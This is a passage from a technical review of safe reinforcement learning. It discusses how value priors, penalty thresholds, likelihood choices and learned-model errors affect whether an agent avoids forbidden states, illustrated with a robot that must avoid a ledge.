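Statistical theory supports combining a light-tailed prior with heavy-tailed errors, at least in simpler settings. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) proves a robustness result for regressions with outliers, assuming that the prior density of the coefficients falls off exponentially and that the prior for the noise scale meets a further condition. The designer's Gaussian prior falls off even faster. However, O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the available theorems did not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine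 use, and an agent with a learned dynamics model is even more complex.

Much of this literature recommends the reverse, with heavy tails on the prior. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) assumes that the data are trustworthy and replaces Gaussian priors with heavy-tailed ones, so that the data override a mistaken prior. Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi, in *A case for robust Bayesian priors with applications to clinical trials*, also use heavy-tailed priors to analyze a large trial in Venezuela, with prior information from an earlier trial in Finland. They consider it an advantage that the analysis discards the Finnish information if the Venezuelan results conflict with it.

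This would be disastrous for the robot. Suppose the designer's prior is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, centred on −20 with scale 1, and the likelihood is Gaussian with a noise level of 2. A single imagined crossing worth 8 then moves the ledge's most probable value from −20 to 7.4.

Mixing in a vague prior has the same effect. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes this method for analyses that borrow information from earlier studies. The analyst gives a weakly informative distribution a small weight, equal to the probability that the earlier studies are irrelevant. Suppose the robot's designer puts 99 per cent of the weight on the original prior and 1 per cent on a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After one target of 8, the original prior's weight falls to about 5 × 10⁻³², and the ledge's expected value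 is 7.7. Reducing the vague prior's initial weight to one in a million would make no practical difference.

The two recommendations differ because they concern different kinds of data. The results of a clinical trial come from real patients and deserve more trust than those of an older trial in another country. An imagined crossing comes from a model with no data from the ledge. An agent could reasonably use a likelihood that gives less weight to imagined returns than to real ones.

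### Giving high values zero probability

A designer who wants a firmer guarantee can truncate the prior, for example by giving zero probability to any value of the ledge above −10. No evidence can undo this cutoff, just as none can undo a failure that the model treats as certain. After a thousand independent targets of 8, the posterior concentrates just below −10. Ordinary values cannot fall below 0, so a greedy robot still avoids the ledge whenever an ordinary action is available.

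But the cutoff also prevents the agent from correcting a mistake by the designer. Suppose the designer also marks a sturdy ramp whose true value is 8. Under the Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the error could be corrected with 34 real crossings, perhaps by a human operator. Under the cutoff, the robot takes the long route forever, however many crossings it observes, and loses a value of 3 on every trip.

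When the cutoff stops evidence from raising a value, that evidence can distort other beliefs. If the program also estimates the noise level, targets of 8 for a value that cannot exceed −10 push the estimate up towards 18. The program then gives less weight to targets for any other state-action pairs that share this noise level. In a likelihood based on the Bellman equation, the error can spread to neighbouring states. If the robot crosses the ramp and receives a reward of 0, the value of the far side must be the ramp's value divided by 0.9, so it cannot exceed −11.1. The robot would then avoid the far side even when a safe route leads there.

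If the likelihood allows no error, the posterior can be undefined. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) derives a posterior over optimal values when rewards contain no noise. Its theorem requires every set of values that satisfies the observed Bellman equations to have nonzero prior density. If the prior rules out all such sets, the normalising constant is zero and the formula defines no posterior.

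### Tests of the usual assumptions in deep Q-learning

The Gaussian likelihood is popular largely because it corresponds to the squared error that most value-learning programs already minimise. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) provides the strongest test of this likelihood, using a Bayesian form of deep Q-learning in which a neural network estimates values and the posterior is over the network's weights. The agent has no dynamics model. It repeatedly samples a network from the posterior and follows that network's greedy policy for a while.

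The first step was to vary the temperature T, which raises the posterior density to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the agent uses the standard Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate the posterior around its peak, and T = 0 keeps only the most probable weights. If the prior and likelihood are right, T = 1 should work best.

In practice, the agent's returns, averaged over 50 runs, rose as the posterior's temperature fell on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. This happened even in Breakout, the game on which van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the settings for T = 1. It also happened in Deep Sea, a test of exploration in which the agent must accept a series of small losses to reach a large reward. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect and often take it as a sign that the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

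Lowering the temperature would not protect the robot. It multiplies the precision of the prior and of the targets by the same factor, so the spread around the ledge's expected value shrinks but the expected value stays the same.

To check the likelihood, van der Vaart and colleagues examined temporal-difference errors, the gaps between bootstrapped targets and current values. Most Bayesian versions of Q-learning assume these errors are Gaussian. An old argument for this is that a return is a sum of many rewards, so the central limit theorem should make it roughly Gaussian. But the theorem in its usual form needs many independent terms, and in many tasks most rewards are zero, and the current and next values depend on the same future rewards.

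The researchers trained agents on 19 small environments and collected 8,192 errors from each after 50 million steps. They then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected both a normal distribution and a logistic one, which has somewhat heavier tails, in every environment. (An appendix names the Laplace distribution instead of the logistic.)

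The test's rejection of the Gaussian assumption is weak evidence that the assumption does harm, because with 8,192 errors the test can detect a gap of about one percentage point. The shape of the error distribution also varied greatly between environments, even after rescaling. This is more serious, because it means no single standard likelihood is likely to suit every task.

A better-fitting likelihood did not produce better agents, however. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a flexible distribution to the errors of a trained agent in each MinAtar game, then used it as the likelihood for new agents. The new agents learned nothing in Asterix. In the other three games, T = 1 now did better than T = 0, as theory predicts, but returns were well below those of agents with a Gaussian likelihood and a good prior. The researchers had expected problems because the fitted distributions had sharp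 peaks, which make optimisation difficult, and because errors are much more spread out early in training than in a trained agent. A safety-critical agent with a heavy-tailed likelihood could have similar problems.

Changing the prior worked better. Across 18 environments, the trained weights of a hidden layer were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, than to a normal distribution. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved returns at T = 1 without any retuning. A prior learned from the weights of agents trained on other environments improved returns further, and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. At T = 0, the choice of prior made little difference.

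These priors describe network weights, whereas the robot's designer wants to specify the value of particular state-action pairs. A statement such as "stepping onto the ledge is worth −20" does not translate simply into a distribution over weights, and van der Vaart and colleagues call it nearly impossible to translate real-world priors this way. They show experimentally that the usual priors and likelihoods can fit poorly enough to affect performance, but they did not test whether a low prior on marked pairs persists through training.

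### Replacing value targets with rewards

The Bellman-optimality likelihood of Guo and colleagues compares values with observed rewards, so it needs no value targets. Ho and colleagues develop the same approach and explain why a Gaussian likelihood fits ordinary bootstrapped targets poorly. These targets contain the maximum of several estimated values, and the maximum of random quantities is generally not Gaussian even if each quantity is. The usual methods also ignore the uncertainty in their estimate of the next value.

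Bootstrapped targets also share errors, even when the experience is real. If every crossing of the ledge produces a target of 0 plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the far side, an error in that estimate enters every target. The agent would again become overconfident if it treated a hundred real crossings as a hundred independent measurements.

Under the reward-based likelihood, by contrast, a second visit to the same pair adds nothing when rewards contain no noise. In that case, each newly observed pair adds one exact equation that the values must satisfy, which removes one dimension from the set of possible values. A thousand identical imagined crossings could therefore add at most one equation.

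But a single equation can overturn the prior. Suppose the agent treats an imagined reward of 0 for stepping onto the ledge as an observation, with a tolerance ε of 0.01. If the agent is already sure that the far side is worth 9, the ledge's value rises from −20 to 8.1. If the far side's value instead has a prior standard deviation of 5, the ledge's value rises only to −18.7, but the far side's value falls from 9 to about −20.8. The agent must therefore either leave imagined rewards out of this likelihood or subtract from them the penalty of 28.1 implied by the designer's value of −20.

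Misspecification takes an unusual form here. Ho and colleagues return to the example of an agent that can stay where it is or leave, with a reward of −1 either way. Without discounting, if the agent believes staying is the better action, the value of staying appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and cancels out. The equation then predicts a reward of 0 for staying, whether the agent thinks staying is worth 5 or 5,000. Both beliefs miss the observed reward by exactly 1, so they have the same likelihood.

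Ho and colleagues prove that this happens in general when some policy never reaches the goal. The total likelihood, summed over all the values that favour certain policies of this kind, is infinite for every dataset, even one that includes every state-action pair. Only the prior keeps such values in check, and a wide prior does so poorly. With a prior standard deviation of 10 and a tolerance of 2, both taken from the paper's example, the agent gives about 79 per cent probability to staying being better, even after trying both actions. With a tolerance of 0.1, that probability falls to about 1 in 10²⁰. (These probabilities are calculations from the paper's example, not figures it reports.)

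Discounting reduces the problem because the terms no longer cancel completely. At the robot's discount factor, a value of 20 for staying forever implies a reward of 2 per step, which the agent can compare with the rewards it receives. But if the tolerance is large, the observed rewards still change a wide prior only slightly.

A small tolerance also improved behaviour in Deep Sea. Ho and colleagues computed the posterior exactly on a grid five steps deep and averaged the results over ten runs. With a small enough tolerance, the agent soon settled on the best policy. At 0.1 and above, it kept choosing worse policies even after it had seen every pair, and at 0.5 and above every method failed. The reward-based posterior outperformed the bootstrapped alternatives at tolerances of 0.01 and 0.1, but one of them outperformed it at 0.02.

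When calculating the posterior exactly is impractical, small tolerances make it harder to approximate. Ho and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, could not reliably identify the best policy at a tolerance of 0.01 with 2,000 iterations per episode. Guo and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by reducing the artificial noise in stages and checking that the sampler still worked at each stage. Ho and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the dynamics and rewards to build a prior that excludes or penalises policies that never reach the goal, but they leave designing such priors to future work.

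## How low the value must be and how accurate the model

A forbidden value can fail to protect the robot even if no evidence changes it. The rewards on the way to the ledge may outweigh it, or the dynamics model may fail to predict that an action leads there. To separate these problems from the previous ones, suppose that the ledge's value stays at exactly −20, whatever the agent observes or imagines.

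### The order of the actions

An action is safe if the agent can still avoid the forbidden region forever after taking it. A greedy agent picks the highest-valued action in its present state, so it stays safe if the best safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one in each state where a safe action exists. Only this order matters, so values of −20 and −2,000 lead to the same policy if both produce this order.

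*Safe Value Functions* gives a condition under which a penalty for failure guarantees the order. In discrete time, the condition is

largest reward for an unsafe action + γ × highest value after one < smallest reward for a safe action + γ × lowest value after one

This is stricter than necessary, because it compares actions from different states, which the agent never has to choose between. But it leads to a simple theorem. Suppose the agent pays a penalty p once, on reaching failure, and earns nothing afterwards. Suppose also that failure follows within T steps of entering any irrecoverable state. Then there is a finite threshold p\* such that, for every larger penalty, all optimal policies are safe and none of them earns less than the best safe policy. The paper's formula for the threshold is

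p\* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V_min]/γ^T

Here R is the largest reward available once failure is inevitable, D is the largest reward for an unsafe action minus the smallest for a safe one, and V_min is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe.

The proof works because an agent in an irrecoverable state must incur the penalty p within T steps, so the state's value falls without limit as p grows. A safe policy never incurs p, so its value doesn't change. A penalty far above the threshold therefore does no harm in theory.

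The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, exactly computed optimal values and a limit on the delay. In continuous time, this limit conflicts with smooth models of motion, which often predict that a system can hover at the edge of failure for an arbitrarily long time. Real systems seldom do this; for example, a robot that has driven off a shelf hits the floor after a fixed time.

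### How long a delay the value can cover

Thomas and colleagues derive a similar threshold for a penalty C that the agent pays at every step after failure. Let H be the longest possible delay, in steps, between an unsafe action and the first penalty. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward r_max on each of those H steps, so the value of an unsafe action is at most

r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ)

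A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward. The unsafe action ranks lower whenever the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For the robot, r_max is 1, r_min is 0 and γ is 0.9, so C must exceed 1/0.9^H − 1. The forbidden value is −C/(1 − γ), or −10C.

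| Longest delay before failure | Forbidden value must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 step | −1.1 |
| 5 steps | −6.9 |
| 10 steps | −18.7 |
| 20 steps | −72 |
| 40 steps | −667 |

The robot's −20 is therefore just low enough to cover a delay of ten steps. An unsafe action that leads to the ledge after ten steps is worth at most −0.5, but one that leads there after eleven could be worth 0.6, more than a safe action that never earns anything.

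*Safe Value Functions* gives the same answer by a different method. With T = 9, which leaves ten steps between the unsafe action and failure, its threshold is a penalty of 19.7. The failing step may earn a reward of 1, so the net value at failure is −18.7.

Thomas and colleagues define the delay as starting at the irrecoverable state, but in their proof they count from the action that leads there, one step earlier. A designer who measures ten steps from the irrecoverable state should therefore use H = 11. The forbidden value must then be below −21.9, so −20 is no longer low enough.

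Both formulas are conservative because they assume the best possible rewards on the way to failure and the worst elsewhere. If the long route, worth 5, is always available, a value of −20 is low enough for delays of up to 17 steps.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, so marking a danger as early as possible helps. If the designer marks only the robot's impact with the floor, and the fall takes ten steps, the impact needs a value below −18.7. If the designer instead marks the step over the edge, the penalty follows the preceding action by only one step, and a value of −1.1 is enough.

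The forbidden value can also be less negative when the agent is far-sighted. For a ten-step delay, a forbidden value of −10.6 is low enough with a discount factor of 0.99, but it must be below −2,046 with a discount factor of 0.5, even though ordinary values reach 100 in the first case and only 2 in the second.

### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

Larger penalties are harmless in theory, but they can cause problems in practice because practical agents approximate their values. If a designer sets every forbidden value to −1,000,000, a neural network may have to represent everything from −1,000,000 to 10. The difference between routes worth 5 and 8 is a tiny fraction of that range, and a small relative error near the ledge can exceed it. *Safe Value Functions* warns that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerically ill-conditioned problems, and recommends the smallest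 penalty that is large enough. The paper also notes that its theorem does not hold for neural networks, because changing the value of an unsafe state can change the values of safe ones.

Experiments and optimisation theory support the warning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid from 0 to 5 and found that larger penalties made learning take longer. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalty coefficients in deep reinforcement learning can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative.

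A better reward function can reduce the penalty needed. *Safe Value Functions* illustrates this with a simplified satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward only for stopping at its target position, any penalty above zero is enough. If it instead earns 1 whenever it is near the target distance, at any speed, it can also earn rewards on its way to failure, and the penalty has to be 111. A reward function that punishes high speed requires a penalty of 136, because it lowers the value of some safe states.

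Many practical agents also violate the assumption of a greedy policy. Soft actor-critic, which Thomas and colleagues build on, adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, although a large enough penalty brings the probability of each unsafe action as close to zero as the designer likes. If the robot can choose only between an action worth 5 and stepping onto the ledge, worth −20, it steps onto the ledge with a probability of about 1 in 10¹¹ at a temperature of 1, but nearly 0.7 per cent at a temperature of 5.

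Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is safe, so a designer can train with an entropy bonus and remove the randomness before deployment. The bonus also helps by favoring states further from a cliff, since states near the edge offer fewer safe actions and therefore less entropy. In Massiani and colleagues' experiments, the policy's most likely path moved further from the edge as the temperature rose.

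### A model that underestimates the danger

All of these thresholds assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. Suppose the robot can also reach the bay by cutting a corner next to the ledge. The step earns nothing. With probability 1 − q it takes the robot to a spot worth 8, and with probability q the robot slips and has to step onto the ledge, which is worth −20. The value of cutting the corner is

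0.9 × [8(1 − q) − 20q] = 7.2 − 25.2q

The long route is worth 5, so the robot avoids the corner only if its model's estimate of q is above 2.2/25.2, or 8.7 per cent. If the true probability is 15 per cent but the model predicts 5 per cent, the robot cuts the corner because it expects a value of 5.9, when the true value is 3.4. It then falls on about one trip in seven, even though the prior on the ledge works as the designer intended.

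A lower forbidden value tolerates more error.

| Value of the ledge | Predicted slip probability needed to avoid the corner |
|---|---|
| −20 | 8.7% |
| −41 | 5.0% |
| −100 | 2.3% |
| −1,000 | 0.24% |

But if the model predicts no chance of slipping, cutting the corner is worth 7.2 whatever the value of the ledge. A very low value also means that a small false alarm can put the robot off a safe route. If the ledge is worth −1,000 and the model wrongly predicts a 0.6 per cent chance of slipping onto it at the start of the long route, that route's value falls from 5 to −0.4, and the robot would stand still instead.

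A perfect model doesn't remove the risk either. If the robot's model correctly puts the probability of slipping at 5 per cent, the robot still cuts the corner and falls on one trip in twenty. When outcomes are random, the agent will sometimes accept a chance of receiving the forbidden value of −20.

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a given policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, measure the error in each state by adding up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every next state. Call the largest such total ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts correctly, the original lemma limits the error in value to

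γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

and Lobel and Parr improve this to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

In the corner example, the model's probability of slipping is 0.1 too low and its probability of not slipping is 0.1 too high, so ε is 0.2. If the model were this wrong at every step, the original bound on the error in value would be 9 and the new bound would be 4.7, on a scale where no value can exceed 10. The original lemma in effect counts another 0.1 of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and true distributions, which shrinks by at most a tenth of its current size at each step. They also construct an example whose error equals the new bound, so no general bound can be smaller.

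The bound grows in proportion to the range of rewards. A ledge worth −20 corresponds to −2 per step, which widens the robot's reward range from 1 to 3 and raises the bound from 4.7 to 14.2. With a ledge worth −200, the bound is 99. Lowering the forbidden value deters the robot more strongly from predicted dangers, but it also increases the effect of prediction errors.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, connect the agent's performance to how much information the model lacks about its environment. Their agent, SOReL, learns a posterior over dynamics and reward models from recorded data alone. They measure the error of each model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities of what happens. Averaging this over the posterior and over the state-action pairs that a policy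 visits gives the posterior information loss, I. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return of the policy that is best under the posterior. They prove that

regret ≤ 2R_max × √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ)))

where R_max is the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, and I is the largest loss under any policy.

For the robot with its ledge, R_max is 30. Regret can never exceed R_max, so the bound is informative only if I is below 0.029. Predicting a slip probability of 5 per cent when the truth is 15 per cent gives a divergence of 0.070, so a model this wrong everywhere would get no useful guarantee. If the model gives zero probability to a slip that can happen, the divergence is infinite. The 2025 version of the work, *SOReL and TOReL* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues), calls the bound too conservative for most applications and very sensitive to model errors when γ is close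 to 1.

The information loss is more useful as a warning sign. For Gaussian models, it is the sum of the squared error of the average prediction and the variance of the predictions across the posterior, both divided by twice the noise variance. If the first term is much larger than the second, the model is overconfident. Fellows and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, this comparison correctly flagged predictions from small datasets as unreliable. Where the two terms matched, SOReL's predicted returns were off by 120 on average, against 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating a policy's value from recorded data. On a hopping robot, the errors were 70 and 550.

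Two features would limit this check near a ledge. SOReL estimates the squared error from the recorded data, which may contain no visits to the ledge. It also predicts performance by the median return, partly because the median is insensitive to rare, pessimistic outcomes. Even if the robot slips on 40 per cent of its trips around the corner, the median trip is a success. Fellows and colleagues mention lower quantiles as an alternative, which would suit a safety designer better.

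### A guarantee for calibrated models

Thomas and colleagues' model predicts a set of possible next states, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities. The model is calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state-action pair. Their theory assumes a deterministic environment, so whether the agent slips depends on a fact it doesn't know, such as whether the floor at the corner is wet.

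The agent computes pessimistic values by assuming the worst state in each set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min max Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the predicted next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Repeating this update converges to the same values from any starting values, because each repetition multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate sets of values by at most γ.

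By the theorem, the greedy action in a state is safe if C satisfies the bound above and some action in that state has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The proof uses the fact that the true next state is always in the predicted set. The worst case over that set is therefore never better than the true outcome, so pessimistic values never exceed true values. The bound on C puts the true value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is also below that threshold. An action that reaches the threshold therefore ranks above every unsafe action, and the greedy agent chooses a safe one.

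For the robot, r_min/(1 − γ) is 0. If the predicted set for the corner includes both the safe spot and the slip, the pessimistic value of cutting the corner is −18, even if the model assigns the slip a very low probability. If the predictions along the long route are precise enough that the route's pessimistic value is above 0, the theorem guarantees that the robot's choice is safe.

The guarantee requires sets of predicted states that are neither too small nor too large. A model that predicts only firm ground at the corner isn't calibrated, so the theorem no longer applies. A model that allows any action to lead to any state is calibrated, but every action looks disastrous and none reaches the required level. Thomas and colleagues expect this second problem far from the data, but consider it plausible that the agent can find an acceptable action in states it has already visited.

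### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested, departs from the theorem in several ways. It uses an ensemble of neural networks, whose predictions may not include the true next state. More importantly, it averages the value targets across the networks instead of taking the lowest. The researchers found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and discouraged exploration.

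The choice between averaging the networks' predictions and using the worst one could decide whether the robot cuts the corner. If one network in twenty predicts a slip and the others predict none, averaging gives a slip probability of 5 per cent and a value of 5.9 for cutting the corner. Using the worst prediction gives a value of −18. Averaging therefore turns the model's uncertainty about a danger into a small probability of it, which a large reward can outweigh.

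The algorithm also has to estimate the quantities in the bound. It takes r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far and updates C after every episode. The true delay before failure is unknown, so the algorithm uses a rollout length of ten steps, which worked slightly better than five. The policy comes from soft actor-critic, so it is random during training.

Whenever a real or imagined step ends in a marked state, the algorithm uses −C/(1 − γ) as that state's value instead of the network's estimate. This is equivalent to a zero-variance prior on the values of marked states, so no number of imagined rollouts can raise them. The values of all other states still depend on the model.

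The 2021 experiments used four simulated robots. Three, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, had to move forward without falling over. The fourth, a two-legged cheetah, had to run without its head touching the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward wouldn't already encode the safety goal. The comparison included four model-free safety methods and two versions of the same model-based algorithm without a penalty, one with the upright bonus and one without it. They ran each method five times.

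The paper plots returns against the cumulative number of safety violations without reporting totals. Besides its advantage over the model-free methods, the agent had fewer violations than the same algorithm without a penalty, which learned about as efficiently. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower improvement in returns, so the penalty had the intended effect. But it did not eliminate violations, although the theorem guaranteed that it would with a calibrated model. The agent began by collecting data with a random policy, and its first models were trained on little data.

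### How accurate learned models are now

The main obstacle to longer predictions is compounding error. Each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so an early mistake affects all the later ones. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic environments and a fixed sequence of actions. If each single prediction is off by at most ε, and a step of the true dynamics multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L, the error after k steps is at most

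ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

Suppose the robot's model is off by at most 1 centimetre per step. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If L is 1.1, it can reach 16 centimetres after ten steps and 57 after twenty. The model might then predict that the robot will pass safely beside a ledge that it would actually drive over. The designer wants long rollouts to reveal disasters that develop slowly, but the last steps, where such a disaster would appear, are the least reliable.

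Short rollouts, however, rely heavily on the agent's estimate of the value of the last imagined state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes earlier research in which the agent had often never trained its value estimates for those states, which led to large overestimates. Longer rollouts reduce the effect of such errors, because at the robot's discount factor the final estimate is discounted to 35 per cent of its size after ten steps and to 1.5 per cent after forty. The paper's own agent uses long rollouts and stops them when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold.

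*SkyJEPA* (2026) predicts the motion of small drones in a learned, compressed representation. Its errors accumulated substantially more slowly than those of a model that predicted the drones' physical state directly.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports that training a model on its own rollouts also improves its long predictions. Singh rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, and compared training on rollouts with ordinary training on single steps. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the model trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of the one trained on rollouts. Training on rollouts also did better on all ten recorded episodes when Singh held them out of the training data. On short test windows, single-step training was slightly better at predicting one step ahead.

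But a safety guarantee also depends on knowing how large the error might be. Many methods still assume a calibrated model, usually in a probabilistic form. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true next state lies within a certain number of predicted standard deviations of the model's mean, throughout learning. Theorems establish this for certain classes of smooth functions. For neural networks, the paper notes only that one-step-ahead predictions can be recalibrated.

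A follow-up to the Robotic World Model penalises uncertainty, which it measures by the disagreement among five networks. Singh tested the released model and found that the disagreement was good at showing which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error at 100 steps, but greatly understated the size of the errors. Over 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent expected from a calibrated Gaussian prediction.

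One cause was that the released program continues every network's rollout from the average of all five predictions, so the differences between their predictions cannot build up as the error does. When Singh continued each network's rollout from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 per cent. The networks also share many internal layers, so information that those layers discard cannot make their predictions differ. Rescaling the uncertainty at each horizon restored the coverage within one standard deviation but not within two, and rare, large errors matter most for safety. The tests used one robot walking in one way, and Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on an agent's behaviour is unknown.

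For the robot, a good ranking is enough to decide where to distrust the model, but not to find the worst case, because the true next state may be far outside the range of the five predictions. *HopCast* (2025) notes that miscalibration can make planners too optimistic or too cautious.

An agent doesn't need a model that is accurate everywhere if it stays where the model is good. Eisele and colleagues use Infoprop to keep imagined rollouts where the model is sufficiently certain, then retrain the model on data from that region. Requiring accuracy only there is more realistic, but the method still has Infoprop's weakness against mistakes that all the networks share.

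### When no policy is perfectly safe

In a random environment, every route may carry some risk, so the designer has to redefine safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and propose a penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × D/K

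Here R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. K is the smallest amount by which two policies can differ in their probability of ending safely. Choosing the safer policy therefore reduces the agent's expected loss from the penalty by at least K times the penalty, while the rewards it gives up total at most D times (R_max − R_min) on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, a D of 20 steps and a K of 1 per cent, the penalty is 2,000.

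The formula is best read as giving a penalty that is large enough, though not always the smallest that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but in their own example, a chain of four states, a smaller penalty that leaves out D still produced safe policies when the environment was close to fully random.

The robot example shows why small differences in risk need such large penalties. Suppose the long route now has a 1 per cent chance of a slip onto the ledge at its first step, and the corner has a 2 per cent chance. The robot chooses the long route only if the ledge is worth less than −234. If the corner's risk is 1.1 per cent, the ledge must be worth less than about −2,400. But once the ledge is worth less than −550, even the long route is worth less than 0, and a robot that can stand still without risk never leaves, which is the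 safest policy but makes the robot useless. If standing still is also risky, no policy is certain to avoid failure, and *Safe Value Functions* predicts that penalties will harm performance.

Thomas and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they try to extend their bound to random environments. They divide actions by whether the smallest achievable probability of disaster is below a threshold p. They assume that an action at or above the threshold leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also note that q cannot be greater than p. These conditions contradict each other, so the formula gives no valid penalty. The conflict arises because actions with risks just below and just above p are almost equally dangerous, so a penalty barely separates them.

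A gap in risk between acceptable and unacceptable actions solves this. If every acceptable action carries a risk of at most 1 per cent, and every unacceptable one leads to disaster within ten steps at least half the time, the same derivation gives a forbidden value of about −50 for the robot. A value prior therefore works best in environments where almost every action is either nearly safe or very dangerous.

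Finding the right penalty is also a problem. Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate it from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In random environments, the estimate grows as the agent keeps entering unsafe states by accident. Those accidents are acceptable for a simulated robot in a grid of lava, but a real robot would have to make them inside a model that predicts them correctly.

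No penalty can reliably hold an agent to a chosen level of risk above zero. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example in which an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer allows a failure probability of up to 0.1. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both choices have the same value, so the agent may fail with any probability from 0 to 1. To allow a small risk but no more, the designer has to impose an explicit limit on the probability of failure.

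## Conservative value priors, the closest tested method

The best experimental evidence about low priors over value comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act until training ends. Ordinary value learning does badly in this setting because it has to estimate values for actions that never appear in the data. Some of those estimates come out too high, and the policy then picks those actions. The agent cannot discover the mistake by trying them during training, as an online agent soon would.

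Valdettaro and colleagues give every state-action pair a low prior mean, so a pair gets a high value only if the data support it. They call this a conservative value prior. Two of them, Valdettaro and Faisal, had tried the idea earlier in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimistic Value Priors* (2024). They reported exact results on a toy problem and preliminary results on one simulated robot task, and suggested making training more stable in future work. The full version appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, with a theorem and much larger experiments.

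### Which values the data determine

The method rests on one equation for each recorded transition:

r = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, π(s′)) + noise

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and π is the policy under evaluation. The noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ². This is the Bellman-equation likelihood described earlier, except that it uses the current policy's next action instead of the best one. If s′ ends the task, the second value is omitted. The agent never observes a value directly, and it learns from each transition only how two unknown values are related.

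Suppose the robot's data cover the long route all the way to the loading bay, where it earns 1 per step from then on. The agent can work backwards from the bay and calculate the value of every step on the route. Suppose the data also contain one step into a side corridor and nothing after it. The value of that step is its reward plus 0.9 times the value of what comes next, which the data don't determine. The pairs on the long route are supported, meaning that the data determine their values under the current policy. The step into the corridor is unsupported, but a method that only copies recorded behaviour might still take it because it appears in the data.

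To find the supported pairs, Valdettaro and colleagues draw an arrow from (s, a) to (s′, π(s′)) for each recorded transition. In a deterministic environment, each pair has at most one outgoing arrow, so a path along the arrows ends either in a loop or at a pair with no data. (A finished task counts as a state that loops back to itself with a reward of 0.) A connected group of n pairs that contains a loop has n arrows and therefore n equations, which have exactly one solution. A group that ends at a pair with no data has only n − 1 equations, so its values can all rise or fall together. If the value of that last pair rises by 1, the value of a pair d steps before it rises by γᵈ.

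### The theorem

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and rewards, and a deterministic policy. Every pair has an independent Gaussian prior with the same mean m and standard deviation τ. The posterior means are then the values that minimise

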